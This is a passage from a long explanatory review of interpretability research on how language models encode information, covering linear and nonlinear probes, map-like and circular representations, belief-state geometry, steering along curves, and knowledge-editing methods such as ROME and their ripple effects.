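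A language model's readout scores each possible next word by taking a weighted sum of the numbers in the final activation. Suppose the final activation is (x, y), and the readout scores "north" as 3x + y and "south" as x − y. A second model could store u = x + y and v = y instead. If it scores "north" as 3u − 2v and "south" as u − 2v, its outputs are exactly the same. Lee and Kondor proved that, under standard technical conditions, the final activations of two models with identical outputs are always related by an affine map, which takes weighted sums and adds constants.

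A probe that reads x from a single coordinate works on the first model but not on the second, where x is u − v. A linear probe works on both because it can use different weights for each. A probe that can use any product of two coordinates also works on both, since x² in the first model becomes u² − 2uv + v² in the second. But a probe limited to a few chosen products may fail, because one product in the first model becomes three in the second.

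Lee and Kondor then ask which families of probes are both stable under every affine map and simple, meaning that each probe in the family is a weighted sum of functions from one fixed, finite list. They prove that the only such families are the polynomials up to some chosen degree, apart from the family whose only probe always outputs zero. Constants have degree 0, linear probes have degree 1, and degree 2 adds squares and products of two coordinates.

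This result depends largely on how the theorem defines simplicity. A neural network probe with 100 hidden units is also stable under affine maps, because each unit starts with a weighted sum, and changing the weights can compensate for the new coordinates. The theorem excludes it because adding two such probes can produce one that needs 200 units, so they don't form the kind of family the theorem requires. Being excluded doesn't make the network more powerful than a polynomial in practice. For an activation of 4,096 numbers, a general degree-2 probe has about 8.4 million weights, with which it could memorise a great deal.

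Lee and Kondor therefore mostly used a smaller version, built around the product of two weighted sums. They tested it on whether a subject and verb agree in number, using Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. They first trained 30 linear probes for each word, then trained a second probe on the resulting 60 scores. The table gives the second probe's AUROC.

| Model | Linear | General degree 2 | Product of two sums | Gain over linear |
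|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.733 | 0.819 | 0.901 | 16.8 points |
| 160 million | 0.740 | 0.855 | 0.930 | 19.0 points |
| 410 million | 0.755 | 0.872 | 0.955 | 20.0 points |

The gain of 16.8 to 20.0 points shows that the probe can combine two features, but it isn't evidence that the models represent agreement. Lee and Kondor chose the task because it requires a product. If singular is 1 and plural is −1, the words agree when the product of their values is 1. They also took the subject and the verb from different sentences, to stop the probe from using the identity of the sentence. The model never processed the two words together, so only the probe can have worked out whether they agree. Disc colour in Othello is a product of the same kind.

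The proof about equivalent models applies only to the final readout. Lee and Kondor acknowledge that the middle layers, where researchers usually look for beliefs, may allow different changes of coordinates and therefore require different probes.

### Are single neurons special?

Some coordinates inside a network may be less arbitrary than those at the readout. Each layer of a language model contains neurons. A neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, passes it through a nonlinear function, and adds its output back to the stream. Because the function acts on each neuron separately, replacing two neurons with mixtures of them would generally change what the network computes. The neurons could therefore have individual meanings even if the coordinates of the final activation don't.

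For years, most interpretability researchers thought that individual neurons usually didn't represent single concepts, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers misread the evidence. Much of that evidence came from the image model InceptionV1, where almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. With later improvements to the architecture, and no change in size or training data, 99–100% of them were easy to interpret. Cammarata extends this to networks in general as a working hypothesis.

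*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John, but adds "John" in both cases. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, and a neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with features that researchers extract by training a separate network.

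It is less clear how few neurons a model needs at one time. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to Cammarata's essay, describes neurons as sparse and predictable. In one large Qwen model, keeping only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons in each layer's selected parts raised the prediction loss by just 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), applied the same limit to 23 models. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Even a researcher who understood each of those neurons might struggle to follow what they do together.

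These findings are consistent with Lee and Kondor's theorem, which concerns a different part of the network and establishes only which coordinates are possible. Training may still favour some of them. But if the neurons are meaningful, requiring probes of neurons to be stable under every affine map is too strict, because it gives a meaningful neuron no priority over a random mixture of neurons.

Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, most of which represented concepts related to that fact. This counts against the idea that a model stores each fact in one place, but it does not show whether the neurons work together as a map or as the reusable parts of sentences.

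### Linear encoding as a default

The best argument for expecting linear encoding is that the neurons and attention heads of each layer start by taking weighted sums of the residual stream, so they can directly use information that lies along a direction. Linear methods have also worked for many kinds of information, including sentiment, arithmetic, binding and truth. Geiger and colleagues write that nobody has yet found a pretrained large language model in which a variable that affects the output has a nonlinear representation.

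Nearly all of these studies used methods that can find only linear structure, which makes that record less impressive than it sounds. There is also no general reason for a network that computes nonlinear functions to store everything linearly. Sutter and colleagues consider the evidence for some nonlinear encoding strong. Part of their disagreement with Geiger and colleagues is about definitions. Both groups cite work by Engels and colleagues on features that take up more than one dimension. Geiger and colleagues count these features as linear because each lies in a flat subspace, while Sutter and colleagues list the work among the evidence against linear encoding. Both descriptions can be accurate, because activations can form a curve within a flat subspace.

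The clearest exception comes from small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time. Csordás and colleagues trained such networks to repeat sequences of symbols. According to Geiger and colleagues, the networks stored each symbol as a direction and its position in the sequence as a size, in layers like an onion's.

Suppose that the symbol A adds 1 along its direction if it comes first, 0.1 if it comes second and 0.01 if it comes third. A total of 1.01 then means that A came first and third. In three-symbol sequences made only of A and B, A's total determines B's, so a linear probe for whether A came third can only set a threshold on A's total. The totals with A in third place are 0.01, 0.11, 1.01 and 1.11, and those without it are 0, 0.1, 1 and 1.1. The two sets alternate along the line, so no threshold separates them. Relabelling the Othello board made a linear probe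 work, but here the nonlinearity is harder to attribute to the researcher's choice of question, because the network has to use which symbol came third in order to repeat the sequence.

Language models may never use such a code, but the example shows that gradient-based training can produce one. A linear probe is still a sensible place to start, because it can compute less on its own. If it fails and a nonlinear probe succeeds, the model may store the information nonlinearly, or it may store something simpler from which the probe computes the answer, such as coordinates when the question is about distance. Researchers would learn more by looking for these simpler quantities and checking whether changing them changes the model's answers than by making the probe larger.

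## Places, dates and degrees of belief as positions in a space

A researcher who suspects that a model stores coordinates can train a probe to estimate them, rather than to classify sentences as true or false. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) did this with Llama-2 and Pythia in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, hoping to extract a literal map of the world.

### Latitudes and dates of death

They collected three sets of place names, with about 40,000 from around the world, 30,000 from the United States and 20,000 from New York City. For time, they used the names of historical figures who died between 1000 BC and 2000 AD, the titles of songs, films and books released since 1950, and newspaper headlines from 2010 to 2020. They gave the model one name, title or headline at a time, such as "Los Angeles" or "Cleopatra", and recorded the activation at its last token. Linear probes then estimated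 the latitude and longitude, or the date, from that activation.

The table gives the probes' R² on names left out of their training data. R² is 1 for perfect estimates and 0 for a probe that always predicts the average.

| Names | Linear probe, Llama-2-7b | Linear probe, Llama-2-70b | Nonlinear probe, Llama-2-70b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| Places in the United States | 0.799 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
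| Places in New York City | 0.219 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.788 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| Headlines | 0.564 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

Nonlinear probes with 256 hidden units did hardly any better than linear ones, and sometimes did worse. The fit improved through roughly the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Asking the model for the latitude and longitude before giving the name made almost no difference, so the model apparently retrieves a place's location whenever it reads the name. Putting ten random tokens before the name reduced the fit.

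### Country labels or coordinates

Gurnee and Tegmark point out that a high R² doesn't require a map. Suppose the model has a separate feature for each country, which is 1 for places in that country and 0 for all others. A linear probe could then compute

estimated latitude = 62 × (in Norway) + 42 × (in Italy) + …

A probe trained to predict latitude would correctly put Oslo far north of Rome even if the model had stored only that Oslo is in Norway and Rome is in Italy. The probe would have learned the latitudes of the two countries from the researchers' labels. Its errors within a country would show this, since it would put Milan and Palermo at the same latitude.

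To test this, they trained probes without any places from one country and tested them on that country. They scored each estimate by the share of places that the probe put closer to the true location than it put the correct place, so 0 is perfect and chance is 0.5. In the largest model, this error averaged 0.071 when the training data included other places in the same country and 0.164 when it did not. Leaving out a New York City borough raised the error from 0.262 to 0.433. For historical figures, leaving out a century raised it only from 0.115 to 0.119, but this is an easier test because a missing century usually has training data on both sides.

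The probes tended to put a country left out of their training data in the right direction from the others but not in the right place. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as weak evidence that the model has its own layout, which the probe learns to convert into latitude and longitude. They acknowledge that labels for larger regions could produce the same result.

*World Properties without World Models* (2026) adds support for the explanation in terms of labels. It repeated the test with static word embeddings, which ignore context, and found that they also predict coordinates and years of death on Gurnee and Tegmark's data. Language models did better, but mostly at putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Their advantage was much smaller at ordering places within a country or people within a century, where a map or timeline should help most. Static vectors for Wikipedia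 entries matched Pythia-2.8B on places and Llama-2-7B on years of death.

This does not rule out a map, because a fixed vector could contain coordinates too. The fit of 0.864 within the United States is too good for country labels alone, though state labels might achieve it. But the result shows that a probe can recover coordinates where nothing is using them, because a table of fixed vectors doesn't compare places or draw conclusions about them.

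Gurnee and Tegmark found single neurons in Llama-2 whose activation varied with the location or date of whatever the text mentioned. When they fixed one such neuron in Llama-2-7b at different values, the model changed its prediction of the decade in which a song, film or book was written. Setting a location neuron to zero made the model worse at predicting "Europe" after a phrase such as "one of the oldest cities in". The model therefore uses some of this information, as the accounts Williams reviews require of a representation. But the experiments don't show that the model compares two latitudes to decide which city is further north.

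Later studies have found both accurate and inaccurate maps in models. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) reports that a linear probe located held-out Manhattan intersections with an R² of 0.988. On an untrained network, the same probe reached 0.534 for latitude and 0.474 for longitude, so it could predict about half of the variation before the model had learned anything. The experiment did not test whether the model used the coordinates. *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025) found that a model that had learned relations between nearby places also encoded their overall positions. A nonlinear probe could recover these positions for places outside its training data.

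*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) moved an object's representation within a three-dimensional subspace, which changed where the model said the object was, such as above or to the left of another one. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) also changed models' answers by replacing activations, but its probes reached an R² of at most 0.40, and the features for one kind of spatial problem overlapped little with those for another. The low overlap counts against the idea that models use a single map for all these problems. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025), models of small grids sometimes represented positions by their coordinates and sometimes grouped them by which moves were possible from there. The second arrangement is useful for choosing a move but gives little information about location.

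### Days of the week

Some quantities do not fit on a line. If Monday is 1 and Sunday is 7, the two are as far apart as possible, although they are neighbours. A circle solves this by giving day number d the coordinates

(cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7))

Engels, Michaud and colleagues found such circles for weekdays and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B (*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, 2024). They then gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B problems such as "Two days from Monday is". They replaced the position on the circle with that of another day and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 solved only 8 of the 49 problems despite having a weekday circle, so a model can have the circle without being able to calculate with it.

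A model that solves problems about months may not do so by moving around a circle of months. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B represents months on a circle but works out "six months after August" with its general machinery for adding numbers. It adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When they copied the intermediate result into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14 and never a month. The model had combined the inputs by layer 18, but a probe could not reliably find the answer on a circle until layers 22 to 25.

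It also matters whether the positions between two days mean anything. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved an early activation in Llama-3.1-8B around the weekday circle in equal steps. The output changed slowly near each day and quickly in between. Neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, but adding a time, as in "It was {time} on Monday", moved the activation at most 6.3 degrees towards a neighbouring day. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far.

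They then asked for a time of day, with prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours. The days therefore look more like seven separate labels arranged in a circle than positions on a continuous scale. This may not hold for quantities that vary continuously, such as colour, which Gupta and colleagues leave for later work.

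### Probabilities as a position

The coordinates in a space can also be degrees of belief. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, on sequences of the letters A, B and C. A process with three hidden states produced the letters. At each step it emitted a letter and either stayed in its state or moved to another, with fixed probabilities. The transformer received only the letters.

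An ideal observer who knew these probabilities could not be sure of the current state either, but could hold a probability for each one and update it after every letter:

new probability of state j = (p₁T₁ⱼ + p₂T₂ⱼ + p₃T₃ⱼ) / total

Here p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the observer's current probabilities. T₁ⱼ is the chance that a process in state 1 emits the letter just seen and moves to state j, and T₂ⱼ and T₃ⱼ are the same for states 2 and 3. Dividing by the total makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

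Suppose the observer starts with one third for each state and sees an A. For state 1, the sum is (0.765 + 0.0425 + 0.0425)/3, or about 0.283. For each of the other two, it is (0.00375 + 0.0675 + 0.00375)/3, or 0.025. Dividing each sum by the total of all three gives probabilities of 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075. If the next letter is a B, they become 0.355, 0.593 and 0.052.

Three probabilities that add up to 1 fix a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty about one state. The ideal observer's beliefs after each sequence of letters correspond to one such point, and for this process the points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Shai and colleagues looked for a linear map from the transformer's 64-number activations to these points. The fitted map reproduced the fractal, even when they fitted it on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they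 shuffled which point belonged to which sequence, the fitted map sent all the activations to the centre of the triangle, so the pattern did not come from the fitting method.

For this process, however, the distances between beliefs closely match the distances between next-token predictions, so a model that computed only those predictions could produce much the same picture. Shai and colleagues therefore used a second process, in which the ideal observer has 36 possible belief states, many with identical predictions for the next token. The transformer kept distinctions between beliefs that would matter only later in the sequence. Differences between the ideal beliefs accounted for 95% of the variation in the distances between its representations, while differences in next-token predictions accounted for only 31%.

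The researchers had to join the activations from all the layers to recover the second pattern, because no single layer contained it. A linear map on the joined activations might combine information that the model never combines. They also did not intervene, so they don't know whether the transformer updates its beliefs by anything like the formula. Ordinary language would have far more hidden states than an activation has dimensions, so a model would have to compress them somehow.

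Of these experiments, this one comes closest to Herrmann and Levinstein's alternative to tags, in which a model spreads its confidence over possible situations. Shai and colleagues could look for the possibilities and their probabilities only because they had built the process themselves.

### The mean and spread of a list of numbers

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to an ordinary pretrained model, Llama-3.2-1B. They gave it long lists of whole numbers between 0 and 999, drawn at random from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ, its centre, and standard deviation σ, a measure of its spread. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution. These probabilities show what the model has inferred, and the researchers can check them against the distribution they used.

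They recorded activations at the commas, where the model is about to predict a number. When they kept the spread at 100 and varied the mean from 300 to 700, the activations formed a smooth curve. Varying the spread from 20 to 200 with the mean at 500 gave another curve, at right angles to the first. Models from the OLMo and LFM families produced similar shapes.

Activations for different combinations of mean and spread form a curved surface. If the model stored the mean and spread as independent parts, adding the change due to each should give the activation for a new combination. Sarfati and colleagues predicted activations this way, but their predictions did not match the actual surface. This counts against a simple sentence-like store with one reusable part for "the mean is 600" and another for "the spread is 50".

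In another experiment, the mean of the numbers jumped from 300 to 700 after the first 1,000 numbers. The model's predicted mean followed quickly, while its predicted spread first widened and took about 300 tokens to return to 100. An observer who assumed that all the numbers came from one normal distribution would adapt much more slowly, and after 100 new numbers would estimate the mean at (1,000 × 300 + 100 × 700)/1,100, or about 336. An observer who allowed for sudden changes would also adapt quickly, so the model isn't necessarily less rational. Over a series of jumps, the model adapted faster each time.

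### A family of probes

Sarfati and colleagues read the mean with linear field probes, a method from Yocum and colleagues. Instead of a single direction for the mean, it has one for each possible value:

f(x, μ) = ⟨x, Ψ(μ)⟩

Here x is the activation, Ψ(μ) is the list of weights for the value μ, and the angle brackets stand for a weighted sum. To estimate the mean, the researcher computes f for every candidate value and picks the one with the highest score. For any one value of μ, f is an ordinary linear probe. The family is a "field" because the weights change smoothly with μ.

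The researchers trained the probes to tell apart nine means, from 300 to 700 in steps of 50. Accuracy rose from 0.87 at the first layer to 0.99 at the last, compared with 0.11 for guessing. Neighbouring means had similar weights, and the researchers could estimate the weights for 350 from those for 300 and 400 without training a new probe. Estimating weights this way would make no sense for unordered categories such as cats, dogs and horses.

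The high accuracy at the first layer is a reason for caution. One layer is enough to compute a rough average of the numbers in the prompt, so the early probes may detect a summary of the input rather than an inference from it.

A probe trained on one pair of means worked on nearby pairs but became less accurate further away. This can happen if the activations lie along a half-circle, for example with a mean of 300 at the right-hand end, 500 at the top and 700 at the left-hand end. Increasing the mean from 300 to 350 then moves the activation almost straight up, but the same increase moves it left near 500 and down near 700. A probe that treats a higher position as a larger mean therefore fails around 500 and gets the order backwards near 700.

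Sarfati and colleagues take the local transfer as a sign of curvature, but it can have a simpler cause. If a probe separates 300 from 350 at 325 and keeps that cut-off, it will put both 400 and 450 on the same side, even on a straight line. The curve in the activations themselves is better evidence, and so is what happens when researchers try to move along it.

### Halfway from 300 to 700

The standard way to change a model's prediction, also used in the experiments on truth directions, is to add a fixed vector to its activations. To move the predicted mean from 300 to 500, Sarfati and colleagues subtracted the average last-layer activation for 300 from the one for 700 and added half of the difference to activations for 300. The mean moved to 500, but the spread of the predictions grew well beyond the intended 100. When the researchers instead followed the curve through the activations for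 the means in between, the spread stayed close to 100.

Their explanation is that the straight line leaves the curve, and its midpoint is not an activation the model produces for any normal distribution with a spread of 100. A simplified calculation, not theirs, shows why that can widen the prediction.

The model converts its scores for the possible next numbers n into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. Since each score is a weighted sum of the last layer's activation, averaging two activations also averages their scores, apart from a rescaling step. For an exact normal distribution with a spread of 100, the score is

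−(n − μ)²/20,000

The average of the scores for means of 300 and 700 is then −(n − 500)²/20,000 − 2. Subtracting 2 from every score doesn't change the probabilities, so the averaged scores give exactly the prediction for a mean of 500, and the straight line would work perfectly.

But a model has little to gain from exact scores for numbers that almost never occur. Suppose its scores never fall below −5.

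| Next number | Score, mean 300 | Score, mean 700 | Average of the two | Score, mean 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | −5 | −2.5 | −2 |
| 400 | −0.5 | −4.5 | −2.5 | −0.5 |
| 500 | −2 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| 600 | −4.5 | −0.5 | −2.5 | −0.5 |
| 700 | −5 | 0 | −2.5 | −2 |

The average is nearly flat. At the midpoint of the straight line, the number 300 is 61% as likely as 500, but it should be 14% as likely for a mean of 500 and a spread of 100. The last column is also no longer the average of the second and third plus a constant, so the activation for 500 can't lie halfway between the other two. In this example, the same flattening of the scores bends the path and widens the prediction. Following the curve avoids the problem because it passes through the activation that produces the last column.

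Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, found a similar difference for words. In Llama 3.1 8B, they fitted curves through the activations for weekdays, months, letters and ages. Moving along the weekday curve shifted the model's answer through the days in order, while moving in a straight line made it jump between days that aren't neighbours. For ages, distances along the curve correlated at 0.999 with distances between the model's output distributions, compared with 0.36 for straight-line distances.

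Wurgaft and colleagues intervened at layer 28 of 32, where the activation already largely determines the output. Gupta and colleagues repeated the weekday experiment at layer 2 with the same prompts and got sudden steps instead of a smooth change. Sarfati and colleagues' steering may have the same weakness, since they changed last-layer activations. Their result shows that the model's predictions vary along a curve, but it is weaker evidence of how earlier layers store the mean. But a mean can take any value between 300 and 700, so smooth intermediate positions make more sense for it than for weekdays.

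### Stories as paths

In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to ordinary text. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct short stories and, after each sentence, asked it to rate from 0 to 10 how happy, sad, angry, surprising, frightening or disgusting the story was so far. They treated the six ratings as a position in a space of concepts and the story as a path through it. In one story, the path moves from happiness towards sadness when the hero falls into a hole and finds frightened creatures there, and back when he rescues them.

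Linear probes predicted these ratings from the activation at the end of each sentence, before the model had seen any question. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error was 0.09 for emotions and genres and 0.11 for arbitrary concepts. The researchers also reduced the ratings and the activations to a few dimensions each and compared the distances between concepts in the two spaces. The correlation was 0.92 for emotions and 0.71 even for the arbitrary concepts. The layout of the emotions resembled one that psychologists had derived from human ratings, with one axis for how pleasant an emotion is and another for how intense it is.

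Steering the model towards sadness also raised its ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. The size of these side effects correlated with the distance between the concepts (0.65 for emotions). This looks like the linked updating that Camp described for maps. However, the side effects were larger for the arbitrary concepts, which had no clear shared structure. Sad stories also often contain anger, so a steering direction derived from them may simply include some anger.

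"Belief" has a looser meaning here than in the experiment with hidden states. A happiness rating of 8 out of 10 could mean that the model is certain the story is fairly happy, or that it is fairly confident the story is very happy. Bigelow and colleagues average over the model's possible ratings, which doesn't distinguish between the two. Their concepts also apply to the whole story and have no parts, so this space could not represent that the hero is happy while the creatures are sad.

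### What a true-or-false probe would find

A truth probe would find nothing to classify in most of these activations. The activation at the last token of "Oslo" may encode a latitude, but the text does not yet contain a claim about Oslo. At the end of a full sentence, the probe may find only a judgment of true or false, as in the ten-city example.

If a researcher does attach claims to a position, linear probes can work very well. For the observer who has seen A and then B, the probability that the process is in state 1 or state 2 is 0.355 + 0.593 = 0.948, and the probability that it is in neither is 1 − 0.948 = 0.052. If the activation contains the three probabilities in linear form, a linear probe can read any such claim, and the probabilities of a claim and its denial will always add up to 1. These probes would pass the test on negated sentences that Azaria and Mitchell's probes failed.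 But each claim needs its own sum, as on the map of cities, so the probes would not have found a common mark for truth.

Curvature lets linear probes read even more claims. On a straight line, no single cut-off separates means between 450 and 550 from the rest, because the rest lie on both sides. On the half-circle, those means are the highest points, so a linear probe for height finds them. A different linear probe, for left against right, finds the means above 500. Each would look like an accurate truth probe for its own claim but be useless for the other.

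A researcher unaware of the half-circle might conclude that the model has several unrelated truth directions. Positions in a curved space could therefore explain why some truth directions fail on new material, although none of the studies of truth directions tested this. The failures would also be explained if the model marks truth separately for each subject.

### From number sequences to ordinary facts

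The clearest evidence for positions in a space comes from quantities that a model works out from its prompt. Remembering that Oslo is the capital of Norway is different, because the model learned that fact in training and there are no intermediate answers between Oslo and Bergen. Sarfati and colleagues restrict their conclusions to numerical settings, partly because continuous quantities are harder to find in ordinary language.

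The weekday experiments suggest how a model might represent uncertainty between separate alternatives. Gupta and colleagues used sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." As the two days became more equally likely, the activation mostly kept pointing to one day and moved towards the centre of the circle rather than towards the other day. It ended 21–27% closer to the centre than when the sentence was certain. When the sentence favoured the other day, most activations pointed to that day instead. This resembles a label with a strength attached, which is closer to a tagged sentence than to a place on a map. It is only one example, though, and the uncertainty came from the sentence rather than from gaps in the model's knowledge.

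Places and dates are the best candidates for map-like storage of ordinary facts, because models learn them in training and they vary continuously. Researchers have not yet linked experiments on these facts with experiments on degrees of belief. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes return one date for each historical figure and no measure of how sure the model is. For obscure people, a model's probabilities for the year of death should spread over many years. Researchers could check whether the activation at the person's name encodes that spread as well as the most likely year, as Llama's activations do for lists of numbers. They could also test whether changing the encoded spread makes the model more or less certain without changing its best guess.

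## Changing one fact and seeing what else changes

One way to test for a map, as with the ten cities, is to change one fact and see whether related claims change too. Researchers have run many such experiments, mostly to find ways of correcting models' mistakes. They were not testing format, so we can only infer conclusions about format from their results.

Most of these experiments change the model's weights. An edit to an activation lasts for one run, but an edit to the weights should affect every later use of the fact.

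### Moving the Eiffel Tower

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) edited GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. To find where models retrieve such facts, they ran a model on true statements, then added noise to the tokens naming the subject so that it got the answer wrong. They then restored one activation at a time to its original value. The right answer came back when they restored activations at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to answer, or, unexpectedly, at the last token of the subject's name. The effect at the subject's last token depended on the neurons in the middle layers.

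Their editing method, ROME, treats one of those layers as a lookup table. The layer multiplies k, the vector of its neuron activations at the last token of a name, by a weight matrix W and adds the result, Wk, to the residual stream. So k acts as a key that identifies the subject, and Wk is the value stored under it.

The researchers first computed the tower's key, k\*, by averaging k over about 50 short texts ending in "Eiffel Tower". They then searched for a value, v\*, that makes the model answer "Rome" when the layer outputs it at that token. The search penalised values that changed the model's predictions after "Eiffel Tower is a", since the tower should remain a tower. Finally, they changed W so that k\* retrieves v\*, while disturbing the other stored values as little as possible. Rearranging their formula gives the edited layer's output for any key k:

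new output = Wk + s·(v\* − Wk\*)

s = (k\*·C⁻¹k) / (k\*·C⁻¹k\*)

Here C records how strongly each pair of neurons tends to be active together. The number s is 1 for the tower's own key and close to 0 for a very different key. If s were 0.1 for the Louvre, the edit would push the Louvre towards Rome a tenth as strongly as it pushes the tower.

The edited GPT-J completed "You can get from Berlin to the Eiffel Tower by" with a train to Rome, and "The Eiffel Tower is right across from" with the Vatican. In a test on 2,000 false facts, it gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one for 93.6% of reworded prompts. For prompts about similar subjects that the edit should not affect, it gave the correct answer the higher probability 79.4% of the time, down from 83.0% before the edit.

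This looks like moving a marker on a map, but a list of facts would also explain it. After retrieving "Rome" for the tower, the model could get the Vatican from what it already knows about Rome.

*But is it really in Rome*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes tests mostly on GPT-2. The more revealing ones give the model a city and have it name the tower there. After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model completed "The famous tower in Rome is called the" with "Colosseum", and it still completed the same prompt about Paris with "Eiffel Tower". The first answer is weak evidence, since Rome has other landmarks. The second is harder to reconcile with the idea that the model's beliefs work like a map, because moving the tower to Rome on a map also removes it from Paris. The effects of other edits also depended on the exact name in the prompt. After an edit that made Jeff Bezos's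 mother tongue French, the model gave Spanish as the mother tongue of "the founder of Amazon".

The formula explains these failures. A prompt about a famous tower in Paris doesn't contain the tower's name, so it probably produces no key similar to k\*, and the edit has little effect. The formula also predicts that an edit will spread to subjects with similar keys, whether or not the edited fact implies anything about them. In the same post, editing a fact about "cheese" also shifted the model's predictions for cheddar and feta. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) proposes that correlations between internal representations are the main cause of such side effects. The reverse question therefore shows that ROME changed one entry in a lookup table, but the model might also have a map that the edit never touched.

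### Ripple effects

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tested the consequences of edits systematically with a benchmark called RippleEdits. One edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The table shows the accuracy of three methods on GPT-2 XL, averaged over recent, random and popular facts. MEND uses a second network to make the edits, and MEMIT extends ROME to many facts at once. The scores count only successful edits, and only questions the model could answer before the edit.

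| Category | Example of what should hold afterwards | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Nicholas has Prince as a sibling | 39.1% | 26.5% | 29.0% |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings include Nicholas's | 17.0% | 37.9% | 35.3% |
| Compositionality II | The founder of Prince's record label has Nicholas as a sibling | 13.6% | 37.7% | 39.1% |
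| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same as before | 34.4% | 37.6% | 39.1% |

In a fifth category, subject aliasing, the questions refer to Prince by his full name, and accuracy was at least 86.8% in every setting. The sixth, preservation, tests whether the model still identifies Tyka as his sister. MEMIT's preservation score ranged from 20% for random facts to 100% for popular ones.

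Some of the expected answers are debatable. If Prince and Nicholas are brothers, one could conclude that Prince has Nicholas's mother instead of keeping his own.

Cohen and colleagues examined 200 of ROME's failures on each of three models, and the model gave the old answer in only 20.5% to 27% of them. In the rest it avoided answering, gave another wrong answer or wrote something unrelated, so the edits had mostly disturbed the related facts. These errors don't fit well with the idea that the models store each fact separately, which the low scores might suggest, because separate storage should leave the old answers intact.

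Putting the new fact in the prompt, after "Imagine that", worked better than changing the weights. On the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA, it beat ROME by 29 points on average. LLaMA could therefore infer many of the consequences when the new fact was in the prompt, so poor inference can't explain all of its failures after ROME.

Later methods have improved some scores much more than others. *SUIT* (2025) compared its own method with MEMIT and the newer AlphaEdit on 100 edits to popular facts. SUIT and AlphaEdit scored 100% on aliasing and preservation, but only 26% and 21% on logical generalization. All three methods scored zero on compositionality II, which may partly reflect how the test was set up. *ChainEdit* (2025) also describes logical generalization as the hardest category, and uses chains of logical rules to spread an edit to related facts, as a list of separate sentences would require.

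The benchmark can also overstate how far edits spread. According to *PropMEND* (2025), the answers to 31.9% of the questions about consequences in its test set appear word for word in the edited fact, so a model can get them right by copying.

*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports that typical methods made about 62.5% of the wanted changes on RippleEdits, but also changed 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because a wanted change requires one particular answer, while any different answer counts as an unwanted change. Still, a clean edit to a map should produce most of the wanted changes and few unwanted ones, and a clean edit to a list without inference should produce few of either. The results fit neither pattern, so they are better evidence about the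 edits than about the format.

An edit may also leave the old fact in place. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) found that adding a certain prefix to the prompt could restore the original answers in models edited with MEMIT. The prefix weakened the edit's contribution inside the model, but by about as much when it failed to restore the original answer as when it succeeded. It also helped unedited models recall facts, so better general recall may explain part of the recovery. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) uses the term "surface compliance" for the broader problem of edits that change a model's output without really changing its memory.

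### Training on documents from a false world

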